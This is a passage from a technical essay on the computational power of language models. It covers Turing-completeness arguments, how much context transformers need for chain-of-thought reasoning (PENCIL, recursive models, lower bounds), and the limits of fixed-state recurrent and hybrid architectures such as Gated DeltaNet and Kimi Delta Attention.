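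Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to if-then-else instructions. He and his colleagues later turned the same universal machine into 2,027 rules for the queue method and found a single prompt with which a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied every rule correctly. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the list to 1,857 rules, only 14 of which write two symbols, and did the same with a Llama 4 model.

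Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the test with untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a translation between the universal machine's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Above a certain size, both transformers and recurrent networks followed all 1,857 rules. An untrained network cannot write a sensible sentence, so universality in this sense is very weak evidence of ability.

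This condition is also easy to meet. Cui and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can apply any rule that turns two symbols into one, by building what is essentially a lookup table into its weights. For 250 symbols, the table needs 62,500 units, one for each pair. Everything else the computation needs comes from the queue or the store, and from whoever wrote the program.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but no more powerful. They add that inherent computational limits cannot be why language models fail at planning or reasoning in experiments. This follows only if we ignore how long the computation would take and how hard it might be to find a prompt that produces it. Both matter much more than universality for a superhuman theorem prover.

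Another argument against Turing-completeness applies whatever the size of the window. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) points out that a transformer gives every token at least some minimum probability, including the token that ends the text. A model that picks tokens at random will therefore stop eventually, so it can't carry out computations that run forever. But if the chance of stopping were one in a billion at each step, the model would write a billion tokens on average. The software can also ignore the token that ends the text, and a model that always picks the most probable token never stops by chance.

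### Brains and laptops are finite too

The same post points out that the finite-automaton argument would also make people finite-state machines, because the molecules in a brain can be arranged in only finitely many ways. Even if a brain stored 10¹⁵ bits, the highest estimate Turing cited, it could not correctly compare every pair of strings longer than that. In practice people fail much sooner, and most would struggle to compare two lists of 30 random digits read aloud once.

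A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a finite automaton with about 2 to the power of 10¹¹ states, yet people call it a general-purpose computer. In the discussion *can a finite physical device be turing equivalent*, one commenter objects to this usage because programs on a Turing-equivalent machine must never run out of storage. That is a fair reading of the definition, but no physical system could meet it, so unlimited storage can't be an advantage that people have over AI systems.

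A person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time. So can a language model with an external store, if someone keeps adding disks. An objection based on finite memory therefore can't count the extra paper for people without also counting the extra disks for language models.

A finite memory is enough for any single computation that finishes. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* calculates that if a Turing machine with *N* states and two tape symbols visits *K* cells before it stops, a finite-state machine with *N* × *K* × 2ᴷ states can do the same computation. For the 15-state universal machine and 1,000 cells, that is about 10³⁰⁵ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But recording which of those states the machine is in takes only 1,014 bits, or 127 bytes,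 and whether we can build the machine depends on the number of bits rather than the number of states.

The useful comparison is therefore between how many bits of memory a task needs and how many a system has. The low-memory searches for satisfiability and chess would fit easily in a 131,072-token window, but the table for a 40-city tour would not fit in any context window or in human memory.

### What is left of the objection

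A weaker objection holds for systems that can read their source only once. If an agent reads a long program, keeps a 1,000-token summary and loses access to the original, it cannot reliably detect every one-character change in a later version. Training cannot fix this, because there are more possible programs than summaries. A fingerprint would reveal that something had changed, but not where. Like a person, the agent needs to be able to reread the original.

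The software around a model can therefore add or remove limits. A proof about a transformer with a fixed window cannot rule out general computation by an agent that can use a file system. Likewise, a proof that a transformer with an unlimited window is Turing-complete does not apply to a chat program that discards old messages.

The objection also leaves open what models learn. Someone who understands long addition can add numbers of any length on paper, whereas a model might have learned patterns that work for 10 digits and fail for 50. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* traces part of the disagreement about language models to whether they can learn procedures that generalise as human ones do, given that the computation per token is fixed. The finite-automaton theorem cannot settle this, because a program that has memorised every sum of up to 10 digits and one that applies the general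 method with limited memory are both finite automata.

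## How much context does a transformer need for long reasoning?

When a problem needs more steps than a transformer's layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into its context window and read them back. The window only has to be large enough for the text the model still needs, which can be far less than all the text it writes.

### What a single pass can do

Theorists describe the limits of a single pass with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if logic circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input is. The circuits can get wider as the input grows, but only polynomially. They can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.

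Each layer of a transformer compares tokens with one another, takes weighted averages over the text, and applies the same small network at every position. These steps use only addition, multiplication and division. If the numbers have only about log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens, circuits with majority gates can do this arithmetic in a fixed number of layers, even when adding *n* numbers at once. A transformer with 36 layers therefore corresponds to a circuit with 36 times some fixed number of gate layers, however long the text is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published a proof of this in 2023.

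Suppose someone shuffles five cups *n* times and writes down each rearrangement, and we want to know the final arrangement. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so anyone who follows the shuffles one by one has to remember only 7 bits. Yet most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can find the final arrangement for every *n*, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a single pass fails here because it has too few consecutive steps, and a bigger memory would not help.

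Even then, the limit applies only as *n* grows. A model could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 131,072 shuffles in 17 rounds. If each round took two layers, 36 layers would be enough. So the theorem doesn't show that any particular model fails at any particular length.

### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought makes the cup problem easy. The model writes the new arrangement after each shuffle, for which it needs only the previous arrangement and that shuffle.

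Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of *t* tokens adds in general. If we write CoT(*t*) for the problems that some transformer can solve with such a chain, then

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*), and CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

Here TIME and SPACE stand for what a Turing machine can solve with roughly that many steps or that much memory, and the last bound leaves out logarithmic factors. With only about log *n* tokens, the model gains very little. If a standard conjecture is true, it still cannot determine whether you can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. With about *n* tokens, it can simulate any finite automaton, and with a polynomial number it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a program can solve in polynomial time.

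In the proof of the first bound, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To take the next step, the model must find the symbol last written at the head's current position. Adding up the moves would give that position, but attention computes averages instead of totals, so position 6 appears as 0.6 after 10 tokens and as 0.3 after 20. The model therefore pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical, and the model can look up earlier tokens with a matching position. The construction assumes that attention can put all its weight on exact matches. It also requires a small change to the standard architecture, and its internal numbers need more digits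 as the text grows.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result about circuits in 2024. With a chain of ℓ tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate a circuit of ℓ gates, even if the circuit is ℓ layers deep. The transformer can write down the value of one gate at a time because each gate depends on only a few earlier values.

The disadvantage is that an ordinary chain of thought never erases anything. If a program runs for a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells, at most 1,000 symbols matter at any moment, but the chain still grows to a million tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a million tokens would take up 147 gigabytes of KV cache, compared with 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. Writing the steps down more cleverly can shorten the chain only so far, because under the last of Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, a chain of *t* tokens cannot perform a computation that needs many more than *t*²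 steps.

### Letting the window slide

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window has to grow only with the memory a problem requires, however long the computation takes. If WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] stands for the problems that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can solve with a window of order *s*(*n*), then

WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)],

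as long as the window is at least as long as the input.

A Turing machine can imitate the transformer simply by storing the text in the window, calculating the next token, and dropping the oldest one, which takes memory proportional to the window. To show that a transformer can also imitate a Turing machine, Li and Wang turn the window into the kind of queue that Schuurmans and colleagues kept outside the model. The oldest token slides out of the window once the model has written an updated copy of it at the end. The same weights work for every window length, and only the encoding of distances between tokens has to change, following an explicit formula. But the window still grows with the problem, so the theorem doesn't describe a single fixed system.

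Saving context this way takes a lot of time, because the model may have to copy the whole tape to move the head by one cell. For a million steps on a 1,000-cell tape, the window needs to hold about 1,000 tokens, but the model writes about a billion.

Li and Wang also point out that a transformer could run Leonid Levin's universal search, which solves any search problem as fast as the fastest algorithm for it, up to a constant factor. Like the low-memory argument's ideal searcher, Levin's method needs no knowledge of the problem, but it is too slow to be practical because it runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time. If the best program is *p* bits long, the constant factor is about 2ᵖ, which is 2⁸⁰⁰ for a program of only 100 bytes. A useful searcher therefore needs to know which programs to try first.

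### Erasing finished reasoning

PENCIL, a method from Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, avoids most of this copying by letting the model delete reasoning it has finished with. The model learns to write three extra markers, which we can name "call", "separator" and "return". Whenever it writes a return marker, the software applies this rule:

*context*, call, *thoughts*, separator, *answer*, return → *context*, *answer*.

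The thoughts and all three markers disappear, leaving only the answer. Calls can be nested, as function calls can in a computer program.

Suppose the model has to satisfy three conditions: "not *a*, or *b*", "not *a*, or not *b*", and "*a* or *b*". A depth-first search could go as follows.

| What the model does | What remains after the conditions |
|---|---|
| Opens a call for *a* true and another for *b* true, finds that the second condition fails, and returns from the inner call | *a* true: *b* true fails |
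| Opens a call for *b* false, finds that the first condition fails, and returns | *a* true: *b* true fails, *b* false fails |
| Returns from the outer call | *a* true fails |
| Opens a call for *a* false and another for *b* true, finds that all three conditions hold, and returns from the inner call | *a* true fails; *a* false: *b* true works |
| Returns from the outer call | *a* true fails; *a* false, *b* true works |

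With *n* variables, the full record of such a search can grow as 2ⁿ, but the remaining text grows only with the depth of the search.

An answer can also begin with a new call, so the model can replace its work so far with a summary and continue from there. Yang and colleagues prove that this lets a fixed transformer imitate any Turing machine that takes *T* steps on *S* cells, while writing about *T* tokens and never holding more than about *S* at once. Summarising after every step would take up nearly all its time, so it summarises only once the text is more than twice as long as the summary would be. This keeps the total length of the summaries to at most a constant multiple of the length of the new work.

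To test this, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers with a context window of 2,048 tokens on three kinds of puzzle. The models had 10.6 million parameters for satisfiability and for quantified formulas, the two-player version of satisfiability, and 25.2 million for Einstein's puzzle. In Einstein's puzzle, the owners of five houses differ in nationality, pet and so on, and the model must work out from clues who owns the fish. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 new puzzles.

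| Puzzle | Longest text without erasing | Longest text with erasing | Accuracy, ordinary chain of thought | Accuracy, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Quantified formulas, 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens | 25% | 97% |

For the quantified formulas, the paper's text gives 61 per cent instead of 73 for the ordinary chain of thought. Models that answered without any reasoning scored 51 per cent on satisfiability and 66 per cent on quantified formulas, so the ordinary chain of thought gave almost no benefit at these sizes. Some texts exceeded the window even with erasing, and the software cut them off. On small quantified formulas, with no limit on the window, models could learn the task with either method, though PENCIL needed less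 computation. This suggests that the window caused the failures on the larger puzzles.

These puzzles are tiny by the standards of ordinary software, because ten variables have only 1,024 combinations. The models also learned from solver records that marked exactly what to erase. The results showed that a model with a small context window can carry out a known algorithm, which is easier than working out what is safe to forget in an unfamiliar problem.

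### Moving unfinished work out of the window

PENCIL erases a subproblem once the model has solved it, but until then the subproblem shares the window with everything before it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives each subproblem its own window. The model pauses, writes the subproblem into a fresh context, and calls itself. The new copy returns only its answer to the paused context. The software can store paused contexts on a disk, so only the active context has to fit in the window. The paper distinguishes *local space*, the length of the longest single context, from *global space*, the total length of the active and paused contexts.

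Its main theorem is that recursive models with local space of order *S*(*n*), where *S*(*n*) is at least *n*, can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in 2^(O(*S*(*n*))) steps. A context needs to hold only the input and about log *T* further tokens for a computation of *T* steps.

For example, suppose a model has to work out what cell 400 of a machine's tape holds after step 900. The answer depends only on what cells 399, 400 and 401 held after step 899, where the head was then, and which state the machine was in. The model can work out each cell's contents in a new context, using further contexts for step 898, and so on back to the input. Each context has to hold little more than a step number and a cell number, which have at most 13 digits each even for a trillion steps.

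But paused contexts still count as working memory, because the system will need them again. This example has about 900 of them at its deepest point, and a computation of a trillion steps could have a trillion. The number of calls is even larger. If every question leads to three more, the system makes about 3⁹⁰⁰ calls. Storing the answers would avoid repeated calls, since there are fewer than a million different questions about 900 steps and 900 cells, but the system would then have to keep up to a million answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recursion can be exponentially deep and that the basic model stores no answers.

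For a computation of a million steps on 1,000 cells, the methods compare roughly as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Longest context | Tokens written | Kept outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Sliding window | 1,000 | 1 billion | nothing |
| PENCIL | 1,000 | 1 million | nothing |
| Recursion with the smallest contexts | the input and a few dozen tokens | astronomically many, unless it stores answers | up to a million paused contexts |

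Yang and colleagues also prove that a method that keeps everything in one context can solve at most the problems in SPACE(*S*(*n*)), and summarising can already solve all of these. Recursion can solve more, but only if there is no fixed limit on how deeply the calls nest.

In one experiment, researchers trained models of 3.2 million parameters to search through games of Go on a four-by-four board. All the models learned from the same searches, and an answer counted as correct only if the model reproduced the whole search. On searches like those in training, the recursive model got 91.8 per cent right, compared with 73.4 per cent for an ordinary chain of thought and 71.0 per cent for PENCIL. On longer searches, the recursive model got 38.5 per cent right, chain of thought 1.0 per cent and PENCIL 5.6 per cent. Recursion helped a lot, but the model still failed on most of the longer searches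 even though each context was short.

In another experiment, they trained a model of 3 billion parameters to solve satisfiability puzzles recursively. It scored 98 per cent on easy puzzles, 95 on medium ones and 64 on hard ones, which were not in its training data. GPT-4o, without such training, scored 70, 55 and 49. The training may explain the difference as much as the recursion does. The model's 64 per cent on hard puzzles is also not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

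### Thinking longer with a small state

A looped transformer gets extra steps without writing any text by running its internal activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, asked what such a model can do if it carries only a small state from one round to the next. The model can reread its input in every round but cannot change it, so the state is its only memory. A state with *s* slots, each holding *d* numbers of *p* bits, stores *s* × *d* × *p* bits.

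Zhang proved that an ordinary program can imitate *T* rounds of this loop on an input of length *n* with memory of order

*sdp* + log *n* + log *T*.

The program stores the slots, goes through the input to calculate their next values, and counts the rounds. More rounds therefore need only slightly more memory, to hold a longer counter.

A polylogarithmic state grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, and its square is only 400. Zhang shows that a loop with a state this small cannot solve any P-complete problem, assuming the standard conjecture that some problems in P need more than polylogarithmic memory. The P-complete problems, such as calculating the output of a given logic circuit, are the hardest in P, in the sense that a small-memory method for one would give a small-memory method for all of P. A chain of thought of polynomial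 length can solve every problem in P, because it has room to write down the value of every gate in a circuit that solves the problem.

The conjecture fits what researchers know so far. Even Shalunov's method for evaluating circuits needs memory of order √(*s* log *s*) for *s* gates, which grows much faster than any power of the logarithm. If the conjecture is true, the low-memory argument fails for some problems with polynomial-time solutions, even with unlimited time. The result doesn't give the size at which a given model would fail. It also doesn't cover the more common looped transformers, whose state grows with the text because they carry a set of numbers for every input token.

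Zhang also trained small loops to follow several chains of pointers at once through a table of 16 cells. Average accuracy was about 4 per cent when there were fewer slots than chains, while a loop with a state for every cell was almost always right. A position among 16 cells takes only 4 bits, and one slot had room for many positions, so the models failed because they had not learned to pack several into one slot. Zhang acknowledges this when he says that the slots here are better seen as registers than as bits. Even with enough slots, only some training runs succeeded.

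### When a few bits can replace a long context

*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where logarithmic memory is enough. The paper uses an invented language whose texts come from a tree. The root has a random symbol, each child gets a randomly altered version of its parent's symbol, and the symbols at the lowest level form the text. In one version, the symbols are colours, and every child must have a different colour from its parent.

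A model that generates such a text from left to right, using only the most recent part as context, loses information about the upper levels of the tree. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that the context window must grow in proportion to the length of the whole text. If it grows more slowly, the text will have the wrong overall statistics, and in some colour languages it will almost certainly match no valid tree.

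A model that can write private notes needs to record only its position in the tree and the symbols on the path from the root to that position. If the tree has eight levels of branching, with three branches at each point and two possible symbols, the text has 6,561 symbols. The notes need only 22 bits, 9 for the path and 13 for the position. The length of the notes grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

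Experiments with small transformers agreed with the theory. On texts of 6,561 symbols, models with notes came close to the right statistics with a window of 64 tokens, while models without notes needed far longer windows. For a colour language with texts of 4,096 symbols, models with small windows almost always produced a valid text with notes and almost never without them. Gaitonde and colleagues put the right notes into the training data, so the models did not have to work out what to record.

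This is consistent with Zhang's result because the two concern different tasks. In the tree language, a short path holds all the information needed for the rest of the text. In a P-complete problem such as evaluating a circuit, a later gate may depend on the value of any earlier one, and theorists believe that no short summary can replace all the earlier values. The linear lower bound for the tree language applies only to models that write no notes.

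Creative work probably lies between these cases. A novelist with an outline is a little like the model with its path. But a detail from the first chapter can matter in the last, and a real text has many such links between separate parts of its outline.

### How much a model must write

Even if a model can erase its reasoning, it may have to write a lot of it. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought using a simplified picture of a transformer called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle). Wherever the text is split in two, the model can use only two things from the first part when it produces a token: a summary of *a* bits, prepared without seeing the second part, and up to *b* individual tokens that it chooses to look at. Both limits stay fixed as the text grows.

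Under these conditions, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for each of three problems: deciding whether a list has more 1s than 0s, whether a list contains two numbers that add up with its last number to a multiple of a given number, and whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links.

The proof resembles the counting argument about comparing two strings. Tomlinson and colleagues construct more possible beginnings for the text than *a* bits can distinguish, so two of them must have the same summary. They also add identical tokens to both texts to attract the model's attention. For some ending, the two texts have different correct answers, but the model receives the same information at every step, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both. The argument fails only when the chain is long enough for the model to look at a substantial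 part of the input.

In experiments, the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used on these problems grew roughly in proportion to the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance fell substantially when the limit on reasoning tokens was too low.

However, these bounds depend on a simplified model of the transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, a transformer could decide whether a list has more 1s than 0s in a single pass, because attention can average over the whole list and the internal numbers have enough digits to hold the result. BAPO assumes that real models cannot reliably pass on that much information. The experiments are consistent with this assumption, but they don't rule out that a differently trained model would need fewer tokens. A model with tools could also avoid using those tokens by running a short program that counts the 1s.

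Some problems need a shorter chain of thought than this. Following a chain of pointers takes a number of tokens proportional to the number of pointers followed, even if the table of pointers is much longer. At the other extreme, a chain of thought of polynomial length cannot always give the right answer to an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. Better context management cannot change this, because it reduces how much the model has to hold at once but not the number of steps.

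### Can training find these procedures?

Most of these constructions show what a transformer can express, but training might never find the weights they describe. A model trained on short chains of thought may fail on longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) studies when such a model would succeed on longer chains.

Kraus and colleagues used an idealised learner that sees every example up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Earlier work had shown that this learner also gets longer examples right if the task can be done in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs mainly count tokens and compare the counts. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the whole chain of thought for a problem, the problem is in TC⁰, the class that one pass can already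 handle. So if the model has a fixed vocabulary and a standard way of encoding positions, the learner's guarantee covers no problem outside TC⁰. On any problem outside TC⁰, the learner fails on some longer examples, however far the training examples extend.

Two operations cause most of the trouble. One is copying an arbitrary string, which is hard because the model loses its place when parts of the string repeat. The other is finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Suppose a chain of thought records that cell 7 holds 1, then 0, then 1 again. To find the current value, the model has to pick out the last entry for cell 7, and a method it learned on short texts may fail on long ones.

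Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing how the model writes its chain. They give every cell a unique label, which they call a signpost, so the model can find its place by matching labels. They also have the model record changes instead of values. If cell 7 starts at 0, the record might read "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1". This record has two changes to 1 and one change back, so the cell now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which change came last. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine, and the chain is only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time. The number of labels has to grow with the problem, but a real model with a window of *N* tokens would need only about *N*/2 of them.

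Experiments tested the idea on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 or 50 tokens and tested on sequences up to twice as long. One task was to decide whether a string has an even number of 1s. For 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s, so it only has to compare two counts. Models using this format still worked at twice the training length, while models using a more conventional format failed. On the five-cup problem, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results. These figures come from the best three of seven training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

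The same formats also helped existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to give the final value of a variable after many lines of code, without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code gave the variable's old and new values at each change.

The negative theorem establishes only where one kind of guarantee ends, so it doesn't show that ordinary training must fail. But the tests stopped at 100 tokens, and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands. The format is also hard to apply to open-ended problems. A Turing machine has cells to label and changes to record, but Kraus and colleagues note that the equivalents in a real problem are often unclear.

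## What can a model with a fixed-size recurrent state not do?

A recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size state, which it changes with every token, so it cannot reread earlier text the way a transformer can reread anything still in its window. The fixed size means that each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text gets, but the model may lose details it needs later.

Several kinds of model have a fixed-size recurrent state. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM of the 1990s, pass their state through a small neural network at each step. State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler update that parallel hardware can compute quickly. Linear attention is a simplified form of the attention in a transformer, and it results in a similar design.

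### How the state changes

In ordinary attention, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and compares it with every stored key. It then averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The KV cache, which stores these keys and values, suits this process because the software writes each entry once and, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out, reads it again at every later step.

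Linear attention uses the product of query and key directly as the weight. For a query *q*, the output is then

(*q* · *k*₁)*v*₁ + (*q* · *k*₂)*v*₂ + … + (*q* · *k*ₜ)*v*ₜ = (*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)*q*.

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the model can update it with each token and then discard that token's key and value. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the sum is a 128 by 128 grid of numbers, whether the model has read one token or a million.

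Simply adding everything up soon produces a muddle. Newer models use the gated delta rule, which corrects what is already in the state:

*S*ₜ = α*S*ₜ₋₁ + β(*v* − α*S*ₜ₋₁*k*)*k*ᵀ.

Here *S* is the state and *k* is a key of length one. The model multiplies the old state by α, usually a number between 0 and 1, so old content fades. It then looks up the value the state now gives for this key, α*S*ₜ₋₁*k*, subtracts it from the new value *v*, and writes a fraction β of the difference.

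We can work through this by hand if each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the whole state is two numbers. In this example, α and β are both 1.

| Key | Value to store | Value the state gave before | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | (5, 10) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 11 | (−1, 2) |

After two steps, the state returns the right value for both keys. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with each of them, so storing a value under it changes what they return, and looking up (1, 0) now gives −1 instead of 5. A 128 by 128 grid can hold 128 values without interference, because at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. After that, a new key must overlap with old ones unless some of the old content has faded.

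Gated DeltaNet, a widely used version of this rule, has one α for the whole grid. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which has a separate α for each component of the key and can therefore forget some kinds of content faster than others. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The state was no larger, so the gain came from a better choice of what to keep.

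### Copying and looking things up

A recurrent model must hold all of a string in its state to copy it, so the counting proof for finite automata limits how long the string can be. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. The transformer finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writes the token that follows them there. In their experiments, transformers also learned copying more efficiently and generalised better than fixed-state models. Among the pretrained models of early 2024, transformers were far better at copying text and at retrieving information from it, such as one person's number from a phone book.

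Recurrent models have improved since then. *Kimi Linear* reports tests of small two-layer models on reversing a string of random tokens, looking up several stored pairs, and tracking 64 separate stacks of items. KDA had the highest accuracy on all three tasks as the length grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2 failed on all three.

Lack of room cannot explain that failure. Mamba-2's state had two layers with two heads each and 128 by 128 numbers per head, which is about a million bits at 16 bits per number. Even with a vocabulary of 150,000, the 2,048 tokens would contain only about 35,000 bits. Mamba-2 lets old content fade but doesn't correct it as the delta rule does. With the training it had in these tests, it did not learn to use the space. The counting proof gives the length at which every fixed-state model must fail, but real models can fail at a small fraction of that length.

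A model with a fixed-size recurrent state can need far less memory if the question comes before the text. Suppose a phone book has 10,000 entries with ten-digit numbers. If the model is told whose number to find before it reads the phone book, it needs to store only that number, which takes about 33 bits. If the question comes afterwards, the model must have stored all 10,000 numbers, which take about 42 kilobytes, as well as the names. A harness can avoid this problem by putting the question first or by giving the model the phone book again after the question.

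Writing notes doesn't remove the limit, because the notes also have to pass through the state. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024), which also concerns expressivity, proves that recurrent models with a small state cannot decide whether a network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops, even with a chain of thought. The links can come in any order, so one near the end may close a loop with links from near the beginning. Transformers can solve this problem easily. The paper also proves that a recurrent model with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P if it is given either a tool that retrieves passages from the text or a single transformer layer.

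In general, a transformer could not get the same benefits from a much smaller cache, according to Haris and Onak (2025) in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*. They proved that any method of generating *n* tokens with attention needs space proportional to *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of components in each key and is at least about log *n*. The proof relies on a known result about two people, one of whom has a list of bits and sends the other a single message about it. The receiver then has to work out one bit of the list. Because the sender doesn't know which bit, the message has to be about as long as the list. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) extends the bound to a variant of attention that compares combinations of tokens.

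The bound holds when the keys and values could be anything. In practice they may follow patterns that allow compression, and Haris and Onak study cases where less space is enough because attention is sparse, meaning only some entries matter. A system could also save memory by storing only the text and recomputing the cache for each new token, but this would take a lot of time.

### Tracking something that changes

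Recurrent models could have an advantage on problems like the five cups. If the usual conjecture is true, a single pass through a transformer cannot solve that puzzle for every number of shuffles. A recurrent model takes a new step for every token, so it could update the arrangement after each shuffle. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other task in a broad family of state-tracking problems can be converted into shuffling five or more objects, so the puzzle is a good test of state tracking in general.

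However, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that common state-space models, such as Mamba, are no better at this than transformers. Mamba multiplies each part of its state by a number and then adds something. The order of the multiplications doesn't change their result, but shuffles depend on order, so swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two gives a different arrangement from swapping the last two first. Stacking a fixed number of such layers still isn't enough to track shuffle sequences of every length, again assuming the conjecture. The paper also found that a single layer learned to combine shuffles when the input determined a whole matrix to multiply the state by.

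The delta rule can do a limited form of this if β can go up to 2. Take the state (3, 8) and the key (0.707, −0.707), with α at 1 and nothing new to store. If β is 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 5.5, and the difference between them is lost. If β is 2, the update swaps them, giving (8, 3). In a state with a single number, a β of 2 flips the number's sign each time a 1 arrives, so the sign shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

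One update can make one swap, but rearranging five cups may take four swaps. DeltaProduct therefore makes several updates per token, which takes more computation. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the α of each component be negative as well as positive, so that a single update can rotate the state. The table shows how many layers are enough for each task.

| Update rule | Odd or even number of 1s | Any shuffles of four cups | Any shuffles of five cups |
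|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| DeltaProduct, two updates per token | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeltaProduct, four updates per token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA performed about as well as ordinary KDA and ran at 96 to 97 per cent of its speed. On shuffles of three and four objects, it handled sequences longer than those in training better than the other KDA versions did. The table covers only expressivity. Siems and colleagues cite work showing that linear recurrent models have trouble correcting small errors, which can build up over a long sequence.

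State tracking also needs far more memory if the model is unsure what happened. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers lists whose items change places at random, with known probabilities. If every move is certain, nine numbers are enough to track ten items. Otherwise, storing a probability for every possible arrangement takes 10! numbers, or about 3.6 million. A smaller record of where each item is likely to be omits how the items' positions depend on each other. A small state may therefore be enough for a searcher that knows its exact situation but too small for one that has to keep many possibilities open.

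### Models that mix both kinds of layer

Developers now often combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which is consistent with the proof that one attention layer is enough. *Kimi Linear* describes a 48-billion-parameter hybrid with three recurrent (KDA) layers for every full-attention layer. Only one layer in four has a cache that grows with the text, so the KV cache is up to 75 per cent smaller than in a comparable model with full attention in every layer. With a million tokens of context, the hybrid generated text up to six times as fast as that model.

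The developers chose this ratio by training smaller models with the same amount of computation and measuring their perplexity on text that differed in kind from the training text. A model's perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it as uncertain as it is about the next token, so lower is better.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity in training | Perplexity in validation |
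|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

All the ratios are within about 3 per cent of the best validation perplexity. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and few tokens depend on an exact detail from far back, so recall could get much worse with little change in perplexity. The comparison also included only models with at least some full attention.

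Tests on reasoning and long texts are more informative. The developers trained three models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens: one with full attention, one hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and one with KDA. The reasoning scores come from the versions trained to follow instructions. The last five rows give scores on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
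|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 80.8 | 83.0 | 81.2 |
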